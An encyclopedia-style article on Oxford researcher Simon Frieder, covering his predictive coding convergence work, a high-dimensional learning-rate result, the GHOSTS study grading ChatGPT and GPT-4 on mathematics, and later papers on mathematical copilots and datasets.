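# Simon Frieder: his career and his research on AI and mathematics

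## Frieder's career and early work on neural network theory

Simon Frieder is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford who works on artificial intelligence (AI) for mathematics. He led *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, a 2023 study in which a team of mostly mathematicians graded the chatbot's answers. He also manages the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets created in 2023 for publicly shared AI models that can reason mathematically. Both projects concern large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that can answer questions in ordinary language because they are trained on text to predict what comes next. His earliest papers instead dealt with a brain-inspired kind of neural network, particularly whether such a network settles into a steady state when it runs.

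Frieder did his doctoral research in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, which lists him as "Frieder Simon", reversing the name order he uses on his papers. His closest collaborator there is Thomas Lukasiewicz, who also has a post at the Vienna University of Technology and co-wrote all seven papers on Oxford's *Frieder Simon* page. A fuller bibliography, *Simon Frieder*, lists at least 15 papers between 2021 and 2024, including one outside his usual subjects on debt-for-nature swaps, deals that forgive part of a country's debt in return for conservation.

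He is also listed as an external affiliate on the *People* page of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's automated theorem proving group at Cambridge. An undated profile, *Simon Frieder*, describes him as a doctoral student and research assistant at Oxford and a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. In the most recent dated description, for NII's July 2026 event *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers*, he is "the main AIMO organiser", from the University of Oxford. Another event listing, Luma's *Open-Source AI4Math*, gives his title as manager of the AI Math Olympiad. It is unclear from public records when he started his doctorate or whether he has finished it. He was a DPhil student (Oxford's term for a PhD student) in 2023, and the profiles that still describe him as a doctoral student are undated.

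Frieder has also collaborated with Philipp Petersen and Julius Berner. Petersen is a mathematician at the University of Vienna who studies what neural networks can approximate and learn. Berner co-authored all three papers on language models and mathematics in Oxford's list.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain in which each level of a hierarchy of neurons predicts the activity of the level below, and only the errors in those predictions travel back up. In 1999 Rao and Ballard built a network of this kind that accounted for several neural responses in the visual cortex. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored predictive coding until 2017, when Whittington and Bogacz used such networks for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Bogacz was later one of Frieder's co-authors on the first paper in Oxford's list, a 2021 study of predictive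 coding networks as associative memories.

An ordinary feedforward network computes each layer from the one before it, in a single pass from input to output. A predictive coding network treats that same computation as a prediction, which the layer's actual activity is free to contradict. In the notation of van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*, layer $\ell$ has activities $a^\ell$, the weights $w^{\ell-1}$ connect it to the layer before, and $f$ is a fixed activation function applied to each unit. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is $\mu^\ell = f(w^{\ell-1}a^{\ell-1})$ and the prediction error is $\epsilon^\ell = a^\ell - \mu^\ell$. The energy of the network adds up the squared errors over all layers:

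$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell (\epsilon^\ell)^2$$

Training on one example starts by fixing the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct label. In the inference phase, the weights stay fixed while the activities of the layers in between move step by step to lower the energy, until they stop changing. In the learning phase that follows, the activities stay fixed and the weights take a step that lowers the same energy. Adjusting a weight requires only the activity on one side of the connection and the error on the other. Backpropagation, the standard training method, must first pass an error signal back through every later layer.

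The smallest case has three units in a row, and $f$ returns its input unchanged. Both weights are 1, the input is 1 and the correct label is 2. A forward pass gives the middle unit an activity of 1, so the whole error (2 − 1 = 1) is at the output, and the energy is 0.5. In the inference phase the middle activity rises to 1.5, which splits the error evenly between the two connections and lowers the energy to 0.25. In the learning phase both weights increase slightly, because both predictions were too low.

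After training, the user fixes only the input. Without a fixed label, the lowest possible energy is zero, and the network reaches it when every layer exactly matches its prediction. The network then gives the same output as a feedforward network with the same weights, so the two are equivalent at test time.

### When the activities settle, and when they don't

All of this assumes that the inference phase settles. Before 2022, the evidence for this was numerical. People ran their networks and watched the activities level off. In *(Non-)Convergence Results for Predictive Coding Networks*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Frieder and Lukasiewicz (2022) replaced this evidence with a proof. They treated the network as a dynamical system, a rule that maps the network's current state to its next one, and asked when applying the rule repeatedly leads to a fixed point,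 a state that the rule leaves unchanged.

Frieder and Lukasiewicz prove that a predictive coding network converges for any input if its weights and the starting values of its activities are sufficiently small. The result holds for both the prediction stage, where the output is free, and the training stage, where the label is fixed. Earlier experimenters who had stayed within these limits could therefore trust their observations.

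The three-unit chain, though simpler than anything in their paper, illustrates why the size of the weights should matter. Let $w$ be the second weight and $\gamma$ the step size. Each inference step multiplies the distance between the middle activity and its resting value by $1 - \gamma(1 + w^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $w = 1$, this factor is zero, and the activity reaches its resting value in one step. With $w = 2$, the factor is −1.5, so the activity overshoots, and each overshoot is 1.5 times as large as the last. Smaller steps would let this chain settle, but if the step size is fixed before training, a network that settles at first can stop settling as its weights grow.

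The paper's negative result is a subtler kind of counterexample. Frieder and Lukasiewicz found a small network that undergoes a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation outside the range of small weights and small starting values. This can happen in any system that moves in discrete steps and has at least two interacting variables. As some parameter passes a threshold, a fixed point that used to attract nearby states starts to repel them, and a closed curve forms around it. A state on the curve stays there and circles the fixed point indefinitely. The network's activities fail to settle even though they need not blow up, which was enough to refute the common belief that these networks always converge.

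Small weights are sufficient for convergence, but many networks with large weights may also converge. The one small counterexample rules out a convergence theorem with no conditions, though it doesn't show how often large networks fail to converge.

A network that comes to rest may still do so at a point that isn't useful, and two years later Frieder, Luca Pinchetti and Lukasiewicz (2024) studied this problem in *Bad Predictive Coding Activation Functions*. They looked at the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. An abstract under an earlier title, *Bad Minima of Predictive Coding Energy Functions*, describes a toy network whose fixed points they could discuss explicitly, and in which training with ReLU does not guarantee the smallest error on the training data. They then trained networks on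 two standard sets of small images, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. ReLU did worse than the other activation functions they tried, and its performance also dropped the most relative to ordinary gradient training. Drawing on this work, van Zwol and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer alternatives such as tanh or a "leaky" ReLU, and warn them against carrying over intuitions from networks trained by backpropagation.

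Frieder also co-wrote *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) with Pinchetti, the first author, and ten others. The paper came with an open-source library for training these networks faster. A small predictive coding network matched backpropagation on handwritten digits, both at about 98.3% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, standard predictive coding reached only 54%, compared with 93% for backpropagation. Van Zwol and colleagues report that other researchers have since trained predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers to competitive accuracy by rescaling the weights, so depth is probably not a permanent barrier. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), by a different group, gives newer bounds on convergence.

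### Learning a boundary in many dimensions

The paper with Petersen belongs to a different branch of theory, the study of how many examples a network needs. An image classifier has one input for every pixel, so the number of input dimensions $d$ is large. Many methods suffer from the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that their performance gets exponentially worse as $d$ grows. In *Dimension-independent learning rates for high-dimensional classification problems*, Lerma-Pineda, Petersen and colleagues (2024) prove that neural networks avoid this kind of exponential slowdown on one family of two-class problems.

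In this family, the boundary between the classes is the graph of a function. A point's label depends on whether a chosen coordinate lies below or above the function's value at the remaining coordinates. The function must belong to a space called $RBV^2$ and have a bounded norm there. This bound roughly limits how much the function bends, as measured through its integrals over flat slices of the domain. One reason to choose this space is that a network with one hidden layer learns functions of this type if its training penalises large weights.

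Given $m$ correctly labelled random examples and $d$ of at least 4, the authors take a class of networks whose size grows with $m$ and pick from it any network that minimises the training loss. The expected share of new points that it gets wrong is then at most of the order

$$m^{-\frac{d+3}{3d+3}+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number as small as one likes. The fraction in the exponent is 7/15 for $d = 4$ and falls towards 1/3 as $d$ increases, but never below it. Leaving $\kappa$ aside, halving the guaranteed error takes about 4.4 times as much data in four dimensions, and about 8 times as much in a very large number of dimensions.

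"Dimension-independent" slightly overstates the result. The constant in front of the bound still depends on $d$, so the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed for a given accuracy. It also assumes a network with the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training may not find. In the paper's experiments, which used two, three and four dimensions, networks learned boundaries normalised by the $RBV^2$ norm, or by the related Barron norm, better than boundaries limited only in height or average size.

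### The turn to language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks social media was full of examples of its mathematics, ranging from brilliant to absurd. In *DPhil the Future*, a column for Oxford's computer science students, Frieder gives these anecdotes as the reason for a rigorous evaluation. Researchers usually evaluate a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The mathematics benchmarks of the time consisted largely of word problems and typically marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Frieder thought this was fine for everyday mathematical reasoning but too crude for advanced mathematics.

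How hard mathematics is to score depends on the form it is written in. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every step follows explicit rules, so a computer can check all of it. Scoring is then nearly automatic, though somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Natural-language mathematics is what mathematicians usually write, a mixture of words and symbols that leaves out steps the reader is expected to fill in. No computer can check it directly. A grader has to decide whether a missing step is a harmless omission or a gap in the argument, and whether an unmentioned edge case would invalidate the proof. Calculations can be scored by comparing the final answer with a key, but a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, and a proof has no final answer to compare.

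Frieder's own example is the integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)). The expression contains no variable, so the answer is that constant times $x$, plus an arbitrary constant. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT began its answer by stating that the integral had no expression in terms of elementary functions. GPT-4, the stronger model at the time, got the right answer but used a pointless substitution that Frieder called "slightly dubious reasoning". Someone grading only against an answer key would give GPT-4 full marks and miss the substitution.

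He suspected that ChatGPT did poorly on such integrals because they are rare in problem collections, and hence in its training data. Training data can also inflate a model's score. If a benchmark's problems or their solutions were in that data, the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and it is especially hard to avoid in mathematics, where the obvious sources of good test problems are published textbooks and old competitions.

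Researchers in automated theorem proving had long focused on formalising mathematics and having computers search for proofs. In 2023 Frieder judged that this approach had not scaled well to graduate-level material, and that language models offered a way to work directly on natural-language mathematics. So he designed a new dataset, GHOSTS, and a more detailed method for rating answers, and recruited people to do the rating. He compared the arrangement to a compiler with the roles swapped, since a human read the program's output and sent back error messages.

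The team worked quickly enough to compare the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT with the 30 January version. Many of the team already knew each other from neural network theory. Of Frieder's seven co-authors on *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Lukasiewicz, Pinchetti and Tommaso Salvatori also wrote papers on predictive coding with him, and Petersen worked with him on the learning-rates paper. The other three were Berner, Alexis Chevalier and Ryan-Rhys Griffiths.

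## Having mathematicians grade ChatGPT and GPT-4

Frieder posted the first version of *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot. The work, including recruiting the graders, had taken three weeks from the first idea. A version that also covered GPT-4 followed in July, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, at the end of the year.

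The word-problem benchmarks of the time were already hard for language models. Google's PaLM solved only 58% of one, GSM8K, even with a calculator. The MATH dataset included competition problems, but each had a short final answer that a program could check. NaturalProofs, a collection of theorems and proofs, was the closest to a graduate-level test, and its scoring relied heavily on the earlier results that each proof cites. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) wanted a scheme that could grade any mathematical answer, from a calculation to a full proof, and would work on a model they could access only through a chat window.

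### The prompts and the marking scheme

Their dataset, GHOSTS, takes its name from the initials of its six parts.

| Part | Prompts | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Prove textbook exercises | Durrett on probability, Munkres on topology, Rudin on functional analysis |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Fill a gap in a proof | A mathematics question site, two textbooks, MATH |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Solve competition problems | Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies* |
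| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Find an integral | Test set of an earlier integration model |
| MATH | 138 | Solve school and competition problems | Random sample of MATH |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | State a definition, name an object from its description, or outline a famous proof | Written by an expert for the study |

These add up to 709. The first version counted 728, and neither version explains the change. The team reworded 24 olympiad problems to see whether the phrasing mattered, but adding those gives 733, so they don't explain the difference.

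Graders rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the instructions illustrate the scale with prime divisors. Answering a number theory question with a passage about differential equations gets 1. For the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37, the answer "8 and 6" gets 2 and "3 and 6" gets 3. For 222, "3 and 37" gets 4, because it leaves out only the divisor 2. A completely correct answer gets 5.

Graders had to attach at least one error code to any rating from 2 to 4. Some codes cover missing information, a few wrong or vague statements, many such statements, wrong computations, and breaking the rules of a puzzle. Five more cover faulty logic: an irrelevant claim, a missing step, a forgotten edge case, an unsupported inference, and a circular argument. Warning codes cover faults that can also occur in correct answers, such as rambling or changing the notation for no reason. Graders also recorded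 how confident the answer sounded and which field of mathematics it belonged to.

One prompt from Rudin's book required ChatGPT to prove that if two sets $A$ and $B$ are compact, so is $A + B$, the set of all sums of a point in $A$ and a point in $B$. The short proof is that the pairs $(a, b)$ form a compact set, addition is continuous, and continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets. ChatGPT replied that the statement was false. Its counterexample was a horizontal and a vertical line segment in the plane, whose sum is a filled square, which it asserted is not compact. The square is compact because it is a closed and bounded set in the plane, so the example agrees with the theorem. Frieder and colleagues rated the answer 2 and marked its confidence as high. They also gave it codes for many wrong statements, a missing step and an unsupported inference, whereas an automatic checker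 could have recorded only that the answer was wrong.

The integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)) from Frieder's Oxford column is also in the dataset, and the 9 January version of ChatGPT made the same mistake on it as the May version he quoted. Every integral in this part of GHOSTS has an elementary answer, so ChatGPT was wrong whenever it said there was none.

The team gave all 709 prompts and the 24 reworded ones to the ChatGPT versions of 9 January and 30 January 2023. They tested GPT-4 on a smaller set, miniGHOSTS, which has ten prompts from each of the 17 files in GHOSTS. They chose each ten so that the 30 January version's ratings had about the same average and spread as in the full file. In total, they rated 1,636 answers.

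### What the models scored

The team set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between the scores for a perfect answer and one that addresses the right question but is entirely wrong.

| Part | ChatGPT, 9 January (GHOSTS) | GPT-4 (miniGHOSTS) |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | Average 3.20 | Average 4.15 |
| Grad-Text | Best on set theory and logic, much worse on the rest | Passed four of five files |
| Holes-in-Proofs | Mostly above 3.5 | Passed all three files |
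| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 75% of answers rated 2, one rated 4, none rated 5 | Failed |
| Symbolic-Integration | Average 2.51 | Average 3.50 |
| MATH | 29% of answers rated 5 | 70% of answers rated 5 |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | Average 4.30 for naming an object from its description | Passed all three files |

ChatGPT generally received lower ratings on questions that a mathematician would find harder, but it sometimes carried out a complicated algebraic manipulation and then failed at simple arithmetic. When asked to fill a gap in an argument that there are 8 multiples of 12 between 1 and 100, it argued that there are none. On olympiad problems it often tried induction but made obvious mistakes. Even in one of its three best olympiad answers, it contradicted itself. It claimed that swapping two neighbouring numbers leaves the parity of an arrangement unchanged, then drew a conclusion that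 requires every swap to change the parity.

Specialised systems did better on the tasks they were built for. The earlier model that supplied the integrals had solved nearly all of its 500 test problems, and Google's Minerva had solved about half of MATH. The comparison with Minerva is a little unfair to ChatGPT, which needed sound reasoning as well as the right answer to earn a 5, while Minerva was graded only on its final answer.

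OpenAI promised "improved factuality and mathematical capabilities" in its release note for the 30 January version. The average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.29, with no consistent gain across the parts. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, a gap of 0.09 could be due to chance. Individual answers changed much more than the average did. In miniGHOSTS, the two versions had about the same number of answers rated 4, but fewer than half of those were to the same prompts. A user who tried a few favourite problems before and after the update could easily have concluded that ChatGPT had improved, or that it had got worse.

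GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT, though the averages in the table probably exaggerate the difference. Olympiad problems and integrals, two of ChatGPT's weakest areas, make up 28% of GHOSTS but only 12% of miniGHOSTS, where every file counts equally. On the 170 prompts given to all three models, which allow a fairer comparison, GPT-4 got almost twice as many perfect ratings as either ChatGPT version and about half as many ratings of 1 or 2. Its answers were also more rambling, and it still made mistakes in simple calculations.

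### A search engine for people who can check it

Frieder concluded that ChatGPT worked best as a mathematical search engine. An ordinary search engine requires a keyword, but ChatGPT could often supply the name of a concept from a description, which helped people who had forgotten the name or never knew it. Frieder says he learned the term "vague topology" this way. He thought ChatGPT was much weaker at proofs and numerical work, and for numerical work he pointed to the new option of letting it call the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

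A weak reasoner can still be useful for looking up a name, because the user can check the result in a minute, whereas checking a proof takes some of the skill needed to write one. Frieder and colleagues recommended ChatGPT as an assistant only to people who could already tell whether its answers were correct. They thought its confident tone was particularly deceptive for students working through the textbooks in the test. ChatGPT hardly ever expressed doubt, even when it was completely wrong. When they asked it whether two differently typeset versions of a statement were equivalent, it answered yes without qualification and gave an explanation. Codex, an older OpenAI model, also answered yes but added that it wasn't sure.

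In the paper's best-known line, the team advises anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam with ChatGPT to copy from their average peer instead. They found that GPT-4 could manage undergraduate mathematics but not graduate mathematics. However, they report no scores for students on the same prompts, so "well below the level of a graduate student" is the graders' judgement of what a student could do. The graders saw half-finished proofs and false counterexamples, so they were probably right that the answers fell below that level, but the paper doesn't measure how far below.

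### How far to trust the ratings

People with at least a master's degree in mathematics, some of them professors, spent several hundred hours grading. The team argued that crowdworkers couldn't do it because they would lack the training. A year later, Frieder called the grading particularly tedious and named reducing the human work it required as one of his next research directions. The team had already made microGHOSTS, a set of 14 difficult prompts with solutions and explanations, so that people without mathematical training could do a first screening.

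The cost also limited how well the graders could check one another. A second person reviewed fewer than ten random answers per dataset and asked the original grader to reconsider any rating that looked wrong. The paper doesn't report how often two graders agreed. That figure would have been useful, because some of the raw ratings in the project's public repository, *GHOSTS*, look inconsistent. ChatGPT received a 4 for correctly giving the greatest common factor of 99 and 100 as 1, because the grader wanted more explanation. It also received a 4 for saying that a class had 140 students when the answer is 130, because its reasoning was right apart from one subtraction. Another answer received a perfect 5 along with an error code, which the rules forbid.

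Graders also missed errors. The paper lists among its three best textbook answers a proof that the intersection of several topologies is again a topology. A topology is a choice of which sets count as "open". ChatGPT's proof claims that the intersection of any collection of open sets is open, which is true only for finite collections. On the real line, the open intervals from −1/$n$ to 1/$n$ have only the point 0 in common, and a single point isn't open there. Leaving out the word "finite" may be a slip of notation, but the code for unsupported inferences is meant to catch such errors.

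Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that graders can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. With a fixed budget, they preferred more prompts to more graders per prompt. They also argue that individual misjudgements should average out because their conclusions are about whole files. That works for random errors, but not if one grader is consistently stricter than another. The team gave harder prompts to more senior mathematicians, so some of the difference between easy and hard files could come from who graded them. Comparisons between models on the same file are safer. It is somewhat reassuring that, between the two versions of the paper, the average for integrals moved only from 2.6 to 2.51 and the share of perfect answers on MATH only from 26% to 29%.

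The choice of prompts affects the overall averages most. The hand-written questions lean towards functional analysis and topology, and the team left out problems that depend on a diagram. ChatGPT's average of 3.20 is specific to this mixture, since more olympiad problems would have lowered it and more definitions would have raised it. ChatGPT got one attempt at each prompt, in a fresh chat with no follow-up. The team used reworded olympiad problems to test whether better phrasing would help. Adding "Let's answer this question step by step", or stating the task more explicitly, reduced false statements and wrong computations but increased errors of logic, and the average rating barely changed.

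Many prompts came from famous textbooks, and ChatGPT had probably seen some of them with solutions. This contamination is a limited threat to the 2023 conclusions, because it raises scores and the main finding was that the scores were low. The team also identified three parts of the dataset where memorised text was unlikely to help much. The integrals had appeared online only in Polish notation, which puts each operation before the quantities it acts on. Engel's solutions are so terse that repeating one wouldn't show understanding. The search questions resemble an oral exam more than a textbook. These parts hold 279 of the 709 prompts, and memorisation could have helped more on the other 430. It could have raised ChatGPT's scores on the search questions too, though a search engine should recall what it has read.

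The models kept changing, and the same prompt could produce a different answer on another day. The team used OpenAI's website because wider programmatic access wasn't yet available, so they couldn't control or even see settings that affect the answers. They recorded the date of every prompt, which makes it possible to work out the model version, but nobody can rerun the exact test once OpenAI withdraws that version. They expected a repeat of the study to give similar averages for each file rather than identical answers.

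### What has changed since 2023

The comparison with graduate students is now out of date. In January 2023 ChatGPT struggled with the exercises in the first chapter of Durrett's probability textbook, but by 2026 language models were proving new theorems at research level. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper on language models in formal mathematics, cites one of many examples, a sharp inequality for sums of independent nonnegative random variables that Weibo Fu and five co-authors published in July 2026. They credited the proof to ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. The inequality has a consequence for Feige's conjecture, which says that if each variable averages at most 1, the sum has at least a 1/e chance (about 37%) of staying below its own average plus 1.

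The old scores therefore don't show what a current model can do, and new scores on the same prompts would be hard to interpret. The prompts that the team could release have been on a public website since 2023, along with graded answers and the graders' corrections, where anyone could collect them as training data. A Stanford catalogue entry, AIMS's *GHOSTS*, still marks the dataset as not saturated, meaning that models have room to improve on it, but the ratings it covers are for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also lists only 478 items, which is the number left after removing the textbook exercises and olympiad problems, the two parts in which GPT-4 still failed a file. The team withheld the text of both parts for copyright reasons.

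The marking scheme has aged better than the models' scores. Frieder wrote at the end of 2023 that the paper was meant not only to assess models that would soon be replaced, but also to show what a better mathematics benchmark would look like and how to build a dataset that varies in more than difficulty. The error codes name faults that a mathematician would look for in any proof, including one written by a person. The 1 to 5 scale is less useful for strong models, because it can't distinguish between them once most answers earn a 5.

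Research problems are also harder to grade because there is no textbook solution to compare with. Frieder and colleagues noted in 2023 that if a model produced a previously unknown proof, a person would still have to judge it. A computer can now do much of that work for formal proofs, and there are now so many of these proofs that researchers are turning to their readability. One of the June 2026 papers cited in *From Solvers to Research* is about reorganising machine-generated formal proofs into modular pieces. Proofs in ordinary language still need a human reader to catch errors such as a missing "finite".

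## How mathematicians use models, and what data models need

The GHOSTS ratings describe single answers to fixed prompts. A mathematician using a model can ask a follow-up question, object to a step, or keep one good idea from an otherwise wrong answer. In 2023 and 2024 Frieder worked on four papers about this kind of use, or about data that might make models better at it. He was first author of two, a survey and a critique of mathematical datasets. Other researchers led the remaining two, which were experiments.

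### The 2023 survey

*Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023), a survey for professional mathematicians, advised against simply asking a model for a complete proof. A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and a single false statement can ruin a proof. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, the chance of a correct proof would shrink exponentially with its length. With a one-in-a-thousand risk per word, a 1,000-word proof would have about a 37% chance of containing no errors. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough picture. The models of 2023 also rarely revised what they had written, whereas mathematicians usually start with a rough sketch and repair it.

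Models could also answer a different question from the one they were asked. When the team asked ChatGPT for a function that is continuous at exactly one point, it offered $x^2$ with the value at 0 changed to 1. That function is continuous everywhere except at 0. A correct answer is the function that equals $x$ when $x$ is rational and 0 when $x$ is irrational, which is continuous only at 0. ChatGPT probably made this mistake because training data contains many more exercises about a single point of discontinuity.

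Frieder and colleagues recommended four uses that keep the mathematician in charge:

- **Searching the literature.** A model can suggest references as well as name a half-remembered concept, though it may invent some or keep recommending the same over-hyped papers.
- **Suggesting an approach.** Its ideas will tend to be the standard ones, which help a newcomer to a field more than an expert.
- **Checking a proof.** The mathematician can often confirm a reported mistake at once, but a clean report proves nothing.
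- **Writing together.** The model drafts part of a proof, then revises it in response to criticism.

Much of the survey's list of weaknesses is now out of date. GPT-4 already got the continuity question right. The survey attributed bad arithmetic to the lack of a built-in calculator, and models now routinely have one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a benchmark of very hard problems, allows a model to run Python code and try several approaches before it submits an answer.

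The survey predicted that language models were "not on a trajectory to replace mathematicians", although automation would gradually take over simple exercises and individual steps of research. Its main evidence, GPT-4's trouble with the Rudin exercises in GHOSTS, is out of date now that models prove new theorems. The forecast is harder to judge, because proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. The survey also correctly predicted progress from combining language models with proof assistants such as Lean.

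### Watching people use the models

The survey drew on an experiment by Katherine Collins and Albert Jiang of Cambridge, who led a team of 14 that included Frieder and Gowers. For *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (2024), the team recruited volunteers ranging from undergraduates to professors. Each volunteer chose one of six topics, each with nine undergraduate-level statements to prove. They tried to prove a different statement with the help of each of three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4), without knowing which one they were using.

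Participants could exchange up to 20 messages with a model before rating each response from 0 to 6 for both mathematical correctness and helpfulness. Those who could already prove the statement had to imagine what help they would have wanted if they couldn't. The team received 25 entries covering 261 interactions. It stored no identifiers, so some of the 25 entries may have come from the same person.

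GPT-4 was the most popular assistant, and nobody ranked it last. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.83, but there were exceptions. One GPT-4 response on linear algebra scored 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and mentioned the rank–nullity theorem, which was what the user needed. Some fully correct responses scored only 3 for helpfulness because they were so long-winded. Grading these responses on correctness alone would have put them in the wrong order for the person trying to write the proof.

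People with little experience of AI tended to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step. Some users got stuck in what the team called "frustration cycles", in which they pointed out an error, got an apology, and then found the same error in the next answer.

The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the same person gave both ratings. A user who overlooks an error has no reason to mark the response down on either scale. Some participants who had doubted they could solve a problem alone rated wrong answers as completely correct. Collins and colleagues suggested that outside experts should rate the conversations as well.

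Three of the co-authors also questioned GPT-4 at length. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to show that

$$3 = \sqrt{1 + 2\sqrt{1 + 3\sqrt{1 + \cdots}}}$$

Hart suggested peeling off one root at a time. Since $3^2 = 1 + 2 \cdot 4$, the next root must equal 4. Since $4^2 = 1 + 3 \cdot 5$, the one after that must equal 5, and so on. GPT-4 followed the suggestion but made hopeless algebra errors each time. GPT-4 did better for Wenda Li, a specialist in formal mathematics. It could identify which values of a variable a proof allowed, and it rejected $\sqrt{2} - 2$ because the argument needed a positive number.

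Gowers noticed that when GPT-4 was asked for an example with certain properties, it would state one immediately and then try to justify it, often with obvious flaws. A mathematician would first work out what the example had to look like. Gowers pointed out that published mathematics also unhelpfully presents the example first and the verification afterwards. This pattern in GPT-4's answers became important in Frieder's later work.

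### Models as science tutors

Alexis Chevalier, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study with Frieder, led a related project at Princeton that Frieder also co-authored. In *Language Models as Science Tutors*, Chevalier, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected 834 questions that a student might ask about a textbook chapter. The researchers who wrote the questions also listed the points a good teacher would cover in reply. Human graders gave GPT-4's answers 92% for correctness.

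Two families of models trained specifically for GSM8K and MATH scored between 0.5% and 28% on the questions that made sense without the chapter. Tulu 2, a general chat model available in the same sizes, scored between 33% and 60%. Training the specialised models to reach final answers did not make them useful to a student, and may have made them worse at conversation.

### What finished proofs leave out

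By the end of 2024 Frieder had turned from testing models to the data behind them. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) argued that existing datasets would not produce the "copilot" they wanted, one that could help with the whole of mathematical research and improve the user's understanding. The 14 authors included Collins and Gowers.

Besides raising the familiar problems of right-or-wrong marking and contamination, the authors objected that most datasets went no further than undergraduate level. Almost all the questions were textbook-style, so the scores did not cover searching for a counterexample, choosing a good definition or guessing an intermediate result. They presented GHOSTS, which four of them had helped to make, as a partial exception, though it had no automatic grading.

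Formal proofs solve the grading problem but create others. People who write proofs in Isabelle, a language comparable to Lean, often split a theorem into pieces small enough for an automated tool to prove. A model that does well on such proofs may be good at using the tool and little else. Duplication is also common. Isabelle's main archive contains at least five separate versions of category theory, and if one is in the training data and another in the test, a model can score well by translating between them.

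Frieder and his colleagues' deeper complaint was that datasets contain results but leave out the work that led to them. Journals accept a proof because it is correct, and page limits encourage authors to condense it. A mathematician who counts some objects in small cases and gets 1, 4 and 44, for example, can look those numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. It lists where they have appeared before, including in path-counting problems and number theory, and the mathematician must then decide which match, if any, is relevant. Frieder and his colleagues wanted datasets to record such chains of steps. They suggested starting with transcripts of lectures and seminars, and perhaps recording conversations at conferences if participants agreed.

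They also proposed collecting "motivated proofs", a 1949 idea of the mathematician George Pólya. A motivated proof explains where each step comes from. Their main example is Cantor's theorem, which states that if a function $f$ assigns a subset of a set $X$ to each element of $X$, then $f$ misses at least one subset.

A polished proof begins by defining the right subset. Let $D$ be the set of all $x$ in $X$ that do not belong to $f(x)$. Suppose that $D = f(y)$ for some $y$. If $y$ is in $D$, then by definition it is not in $f(y)$, which is $D$. If $y$ is not in $D$, then it is not in $f(y)$, so it is in $D$. Both cases are contradictory, so $D$ is not a value of $f$. This completes the proof, but a reader may well wonder how anyone thought of $D$.

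A motivated proof treats the missing subset as an unknown, the set of all $x$ with some property $P$ that is yet to be determined. This set has to differ from $f(y)$ for every $y$, so for each $y$ some element must belong to exactly one of the two sets. Nothing is known about $X$, so the only candidate available is $y$ itself. For $y$ to be that element, it must have property $P$ exactly when it is not in $f(y)$. This condition determines $P$, and the resulting set is $D$.

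The authors asked OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2 for motivated proofs of five elementary results, and gave them examples to follow. Both models often produced what the authors called pseudo-motivation. On Cantor's theorem, for example, o1-preview wrote that "an important question arises", namely whether $x$ belongs to $f(x)$, but gave no reason for asking it. Recognising a motivated proof was easier. All 30 of o1-preview's verdicts on human-written proofs were correct, while Llama accepted most of the unmotivated proofs that a model had written, probably because of their chatty style. The experiment was a trial run, with five theorems and the authors as judges. They called for a larger study and speculated that a model able to motivate its proofs would cope better with new problems.

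### Who checked the answers?

Frieder and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire for anyone who releases a mathematical dataset, extending an existing scheme called "datasheets for datasets". Makers should state whether the data covers only finished results or also the steps before them, and whether any proofs are motivated and who confirmed it. They should give the level of difficulty, the scale they used and who set it. For formal datasets, they should give the exact version of the proof language and its libraries. For mathematics in ordinary language, they should explain what they checked for correctness, how they checked it, and how many people took part.

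The last of these questions mattered even for a benchmark written by experts. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were no more common in the hardest tier, where 19 of 50 problems were faulty, than in the rest, where 128 of 300 were.

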